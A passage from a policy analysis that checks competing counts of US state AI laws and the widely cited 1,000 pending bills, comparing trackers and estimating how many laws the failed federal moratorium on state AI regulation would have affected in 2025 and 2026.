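| Limits on AI in policing, courts and other parts of government | 16 |
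| Total, before removing duplicates | 209 |

This total leaves out the 43 budget items, 20 economic development laws and 46 education laws, nearly all of which fund, study or promote AI. A grant for an AI wildfire forecasting system, for example, restricts nobody. It also leaves out most of the 85 laws on government use, many of which create committees. On Cantwell's reading, the moratorium would have blocked some of these, such as rules on what agencies may buy. But adding all 85 would bring the total to 278, more laws than the survey contains, because the categories overlap.

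The omitted categories may contain a few real regulations. For example, New York passed its rules for companion chatbots in a 2025 budget bill. But the 209 includes laws that the moratorium would hardly have affected, such as those in North Dakota and Utah stating that an AI is not a legal person. These laws and the double counting make 209 a generous upper figure for the laws in the survey.

The count also depends on the version of the moratorium. The deepfake category includes 26 laws on child sexual abuse material and 29 on sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them criminal. Under the House-passed text, removing all 55 would leave about 154 laws at risk. Cantwell expected the ban to block victims' private lawsuits even where it spared criminal penalties, so some of the 55 would still have lost part of their force.

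The survey also includes laws enacted in the six months after the vote. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 121 AI laws enacted by July 1, 2025, and 159 by the end of the year, so about a quarter of that year's laws were enacted after the vote. The same share of the 136 laws that MultiState counted for 2025 is about 33. If these later laws were spread evenly across the subjects, excluding them lowers the high figure from 209 to about 185, or from 154 to about 135 under the House-passed text.

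Several kinds of law are missing from the survey, and these push the number back up:

- **Laws from before 2023.** Hayden notes that a dozen states had already regulated police use of facial recognition. Illinois's 2019 law on AI video interviews is missing too.
- **Most profiling rules in privacy statutes.** The survey has only five laws under data privacy. Of the 17 states on Cantwell's list of profiling opt-outs, Hayden discusses the right in only two, Connecticut and Minnesota.
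- **Autonomous vehicle laws.** Hayden excludes them, while MultiState thought that the moratorium would probably block them.
- **Local ordinances and agency regulations.** The moratorium covered both, but a count of state statutes includes neither. Cantwell mentions bans on rent-setting algorithms in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis.

The facial recognition laws and the other 15 states' profiling rules alone could add 27, which would bring the high figure under the Senate's drafts to a little over 200. Public Citizen's total is therefore possible on a broad reading, but nobody has shown that the entries it counted are the right ones.

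### Why the estimates differ

What a count includes can matter more than the dates it covers. Brookings' *How Different States Are Approaching AI* (2025) counted only 22 AI measures passed in 2025 by June 27, while Tech Policy Press gives 121 for July 1.

Estimates also depend on whether they count laws or provisions, and whether they include laws blocked only in part. The 17 states with profiling opt-outs also require companies to assess the risks of some data processing, including profiling. The moratorium would affect only these two provisions in each state's privacy law, so the laws add 17 to a count of affected laws, 34 to a count of affected provisions, and nothing to a count of laws blocked in full.

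In the table below, "not stated" means that the estimate came without a breakdown.

| Estimate | Maker's position on the moratorium | Period covered | Government-use, privacy and criminal laws | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen: at least 200 | Opposed | Start not stated; to June 2025 | Includes government use and deepfake pornography bans; profiling rules not stated | Entries on a preliminary list |
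| Brennan Center: more than 149 | Opposed | From 2019; published June 27, 2025, but data may end earlier | Not stated | Whole laws |
| Attorneys general: "hundreds" | Opposed | "Many years" back; to May 2025 | Not stated | Enacted laws and pending bills together |
| Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn: 142 | None stated | 2019 to 2024 | Includes all three if AI-related | Whole measures, 15 of them adopted but not enacted |
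| Hayden: 276 | Against broad preemption, open to a narrow form | 2023 to 2025 | Includes 85 on government use, 5 on privacy, and criminal deepfake laws | Whole AI-related laws, whether or not they regulate AI |
| Low figure from Hayden's data: 33, fewer by July 1, 2025 | – | 2023 to 2025 | Mostly excluded | Laws with developer or deployer rules |
| High figure from Hayden's data: 209, or about 185 by July 1, 2025 | – | 2023 to 2025 | Includes 16 on government use, 5 on privacy, and criminal laws (about 154 and 135 without the main criminal group) | Laws with any provision arguably blocked, with some counted twice |

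## What the count of 1,000 pending bills measured

The moratorium's supporters usually said that 1,000 AI bills had been introduced in 2025. Several trackers counted about that many, but the total covers almost any bill related to AI, including many the moratorium would not have affected and some its supporters liked.

### Where the figure came from

Frazier and Thierer (2025) published *1,000 AI Bills* on the legal site Lawfare on May 9, 2025, two days before the House committee released its text. They wrote that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, or "almost eight" a day. They did not name a tracker. They described the "vast majority" of the bills as state bills, so the total also included some from Congress.

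MultiState is a plausible source for the figure, since it was tracking 1,064 state bills by late June. Other trackers had similar counts. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an analysis for the Consumer Federation of America, reports that Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab had 1,065 state bills in its database on August 11. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the NCSL also counted more than 1,000 for the 2025 session.

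The total was therefore about right, but some people concluded too much from it. A week after the Senate vote, Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) claimed that the moratorium "would have stopped in their tracks" more than 1,000 regulatory bills. The moratorium barred enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed them all. Many of the bills weren't regulatory, and by July some were already law and others had failed.

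### The argument about cost and conflict

Frazier and Thierer expected some of the 1,000 bills to fail, but they thought a few demanding laws could cause the harm they warned about even if most of the bills failed. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in May, would have required a yearly third-party inspection of companies that build the largest AI models. If a handful of states passed their own versions, a company might need different auditors in different states, each applying different measures.

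Vague wording would add to the cost. The bills that worried Frazier and Thierer use terms such as "reasonable care", "high-risk" and "consequential decisions", and they define developers and deployers in conflicting ways. A company couldn't be sure what the law required until courts had interpreted each state's version. One large state could also set rules for the whole country. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to many of the leading models because their developers work in California.

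Much of this cost is the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens startups and open-source projects most. Even as he signed Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, Governor Jared Polis warned that a patchwork of state laws would create "a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a national approach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May 2025 that it was very difficult to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that backs AI startups, adds that some state bills burden small developers with no ties to the state.

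This is a serious argument, but the figure of 1,000 does little to support it, because a count of bills doesn't measure how much they conflict. If twenty states introduce the same bill, the count rises by twenty, but a company still faces one set of rules. Frazier and Thierer mention a coalition of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination. They also disliked that law's content, but that is a complaint about strictness, and a uniform federal law could be just as strict.

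Some conflict was real, however. IAPP's *Five Trends in the New State AI Legislative Session* describes a Massachusetts bill that reproduces California's rules for frontier models (the most capable ones), but finds that most of the other frontier-model bills it covers add their own provisions.

A bill can also lose its most burdensome parts before it passes. The version of the RAISE Act that reached New York's governor no longer had the audit requirement that Frazier and Thierer had used as their example, according to *What's up with the States?* in Hyperdimensional, policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter. Texas's broad AI bill, HB 149, dropped many of its duties on private companies before it became law.

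Opponents of the moratorium also argued that 1,000 bills was not unusual. Tech Policy Press' *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* calls the number evidence of "proper state governing", with many legislators trying different solutions to a problem. Winters and Weiland point out that states introduced nearly 250,000 bills in the previous legislative year, so AI bills made up about 0.4% of the total. That small share doesn't answer the argument about cost, since a company must obey a strict AI law however many other bills the state considered.

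### What makes a bill "AI-related"

MultiState tracks legislation for hundreds of clients, who care about bills for different reasons. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that its list combines these perspectives across dozens of subtopics. The list includes study groups, spending on AI education, self-driving cars and facial recognition. It also includes "right to compute" bills, which protect people's access to computing, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. Frazier and Thierer praised Montana's right-to-compute law and Utah's version of a sandbox, but a broad count of AI bills includes such measures along with the ones they wanted to stop.

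Other lists start from a keyword search. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025 that contained chosen AI terms. Roughly 30% of them related to task forces, according to Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*. The count depends heavily on the keywords. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone would miss a bill on rent-setting algorithms that never uses the phrase, and a search for "bias" would include bills unrelated to computers.

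Trackers also sort the bills differently. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) puts 223 of the year's bills under public-sector governance and 64 under biometrics and deepfakes. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counts 64 bills on state use of AI and 301 on deepfakes. The Florida figures are preliminary, but that can't explain why the order of the two categories is reversed.

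Duplicate bills raise the total further. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers. MultiState counts New York's paired bills separately when they are introduced but as one law when they pass, which also makes the success rate look lower.

### Steven Adler's rebuttal

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the claim during the moratorium debate. In an earlier post, *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, he had asked how many of the bills were distinct, how closely they concerned AI, how hard they would be to comply with and how many had passed. When nobody could point him to a full answer, he looked through the bills himself and reviewed other people's analyses. His percentages are rough estimates, but they can be applied to the 1,000 bills in turn:

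- About 40% weren't really about AI, which leaves 600.
- About 90% of the rest put no specific requirement on AI developers, which leaves 60.
- About 80% of state bills never become law, which leaves 12.

Adler concluded that he would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier AI development, and he expected the vast majority of those to fail. His figure is lower than 60 because it covers only the most advanced AI, while the 60 bills could affect any developer. At the same failure rate, 40 proposals would produce about eight laws.

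The last step assumes that bills on developers fail as often as other bills, but they may fail more often. By August 2025, states had passed 68 of the 301 deepfake bills on MultiState's list, or 23%. Fewer than 11% of all 1,080 bills on the list had become law, so the rate for the other bills was below 7%.

Even so, the estimate of 12 was close. MultiState later classified ten of the laws enacted in 2025 as placing mandates on developers. A few of the ten are minor, such as an Oregon law that bars nonhumans from using certain nursing titles.

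Ball reached a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. He had warned about a "torrent" of state AI laws since 2024, and he worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. He accepted the figure of 1,000 as accurate but thought only "several dozen" of the bills were substantively regulatory.

Adler's estimate is narrower in scope than the moratorium, however, which covered deployers and particular uses of AI as well as developers. For example, Texas's SB 815 bars health insurers' reviewers from using an automated decision system to refuse coverage, and a New York law restricts software that helps landlords coordinate rents. Neither law matters much to a company training a frontier model, but the moratorium would probably have blocked both. It might also have covered some of the 40% that Adler set aside as not really about AI, because its definition of an automated decision system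 included ordinary data analytics.

The moratorium could have blocked roughly half of the 1,000 bills if they had passed. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' use or development of AI. The list leaves out criminal and election bills, which include many deepfake proposals. Adding MultiState's 301 deepfake bills brings the total to about 510.

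That is only a rough upper estimate. About 30% of the 210 concern government use, and courts might have spared many of the deepfake bills. However, the two lists also omit some housing bills that the moratorium could have reached. Even so, half is far more than Adler's 60 and far less than Goodwin's 1,000. The estimate also suggests that Frazier and Thierer were wrong to say that "most" state AI bills sought to regulate pre-emptively, since many deepfake bills only punish harmful conduct after it happens.

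### What became of the 2025 bills

By November 21, 2025, 136 of the 1,136 bills on MultiState's list had become law. That is 12%, although MultiState's report gives it as 10%. The laws fell into four groups:

| Type of law | Number |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes or other uses of AI | 65 |
| Places mandates on private developers or deployers | 26 |
| Contains no mandate, such as a law creating a study group | 26 |
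| Places mandates only on the public sector | 19 |

The 110 laws in the deepfake group and the last two groups impose no mandates on private developers or deployers. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) puts their share of the total at 69%, but 110 of 136 is 81%, which is the figure in the full report.

Of the 26 laws with private mandates, ten apply to developers and 16 to deployers, so a count limited to developers misses most of them. Adding the 65 laws on deepfakes and similar conduct brings the number the moratorium might have affected to 91. That total is probably too high, because MultiState expected laws on child sexual abuse and revenge porn to survive.

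In 2025, states mostly did not pass the laws that Frazier and Thierer feared most. About a dozen bills would have placed broad duties on deployers, and no state enacted one modelled on Colorado's law. Virginia came closest, but its governor vetoed the bill. Ball, who thought Colorado's approach badly flawed, wrote that similar proposals had reached nearly 20 states by early 2025 and then "collapsed nearly everywhere".

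Other trackers give very different totals for the same year. The Transparency Coalition (2025), which campaigns for AI regulation, tracked nearly 600 bills, 73 of which had become law by late October.

| Tracker | Date in 2025 | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | June 27 | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| IAPP, cited by Winters and Weiland | July | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| Vanderbilt, cited by Winters and Weiland | August 11 | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
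| Future of Privacy Forum, from Gluck and colleagues | October | 210 | About 19 | 9% |
| Transparency Coalition | Late October | Nearly 600 | 73 | 12% |
| MultiState | November 21 | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |

Timing explains little of the variation, since Brookings found 260 bills in the same week that MultiState reported 1,064.

The difference between Vanderbilt and MultiState is more surprising. In August their lists were almost the same length, but Vanderbilt's had 219 laws and MultiState's had fewer than 120. The lists must therefore contain many different bills or record outcomes differently. Winters and Weiland say Vanderbilt's "includes everything", and a list that includes bills with only brief mentions of AI would contain budgets and other routine bills that usually pass. MultiState merges New York's paired bills, which lowers its number of laws slightly but can't explain a gap of about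 100.

The IAPP's total of 56 bills is small because its tracker is deliberately narrow. *US State AI Legislation* explains that the tracker covers only bills that apply across many sectors, leaving out those on government use, hiring, health insurance and most deepfakes. Winters and Weiland use the total to show how few bills would regulate AI companies in the way that supporters of the moratorium feared. It is a good measure of general AI rules but not of what the moratorium would have blocked, since rules for particular sectors were also at risk. The tracker also treats voluntary measures the same as mandatory ones, so some of the 56 bills may impose fewer duties than they appear to.

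The Future of Privacy Forum's list has almost four times as many bills partly because it includes rules for particular sectors. It leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing and bills on subjects such as education and agriculture. Gluck and colleagues put the share enacted at around 9%, or about 19 laws, and say most of these concern government use or state investment. But they also count 11 new laws that directly affect the private sector. That is more than half of 19, so the number of laws is less certain than the number of bills.

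MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* raises the year's totals to 1,208 bills and 144 laws, and 28 of those laws impose mandates on private developers or deployers. MultiState's tracker page gives 145 laws. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100 laws, as does the NCSL.

### Which bills were still pending

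Tech Policy Press counts 159 AI laws for 2025. Only 38 of them were still proposals when the Senate voted on July 1, and the other 121 had already been enacted. Those 121 belong in the count of enacted laws at risk, so adding 1,000 "pending" bills to that count includes them twice.

Many other bills on the trackers' lists were no longer pending either. Texas, for instance, had finished its regular session and would not hold another until 2027. Trackers keep failed bills in their totals, so MultiState's 1,064 is the number of bills introduced during the session. The number that could still pass on July 1 was certainly lower, but none of these trackers gives it.

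More bills lapsed by the end of the year. MultiState found that 23 of the 44 states entering the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let unfinished bills carry over, while the other 21 did not. The remaining six states were either starting a new session in 2026 or holding no regular session that year.

Looking only at 2025 understates the moratorium's effect on future laws, because the ban would have lasted five or ten years. If states had kept passing 28 laws a year with mandates on private developers or deployers, they would have passed 280 in a decade. This projection is a better estimate of the future effect than a count of one year's proposals, but it assumes that states would have kept passing laws they couldn't enforce.

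### The figure in 2026

Supporters of preemption kept citing the number of bills after the moratorium failed. Hayden reports that in 2026 the White House AI adviser David Sacks complained of "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited "1,200" AI bills introduced that year. That number matches MultiState's total of 1,208 for 2025. NCSL had counted just over 800 for the 2026 session by March 20, although a broader tracker might have had more. Hayden responded with MultiState's figures of 136 laws from 1,136 bills, which are also for 2025.

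The total for 2026 later passed 1,200. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* cites a tally of more than 1,500 bills under consideration. The number of new AI laws did not rise, at least in the first half of the year. Tech Policy Press counts 109 in 29 states by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 in 39 states a year earlier.

Those laws give mixed evidence on the patchwork argument. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, and most built on laws California and New York passed in 2025. But Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age verification, so a company operating nationally could still face different rules in different states.

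Illinois copied the main transparency rules for frontier models from California and New York, then added third-party audits starting in 2028. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as a step towards a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still objected to inconsistent definitions and duties.

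The mid-year count of 109 leaves out the laws that California's governor signed in September. California's legislature considered 96 AI bills in 2026 and passed fewer than half. By November 20, Texas lawmakers had filed more than 30 AI bills for 2027.
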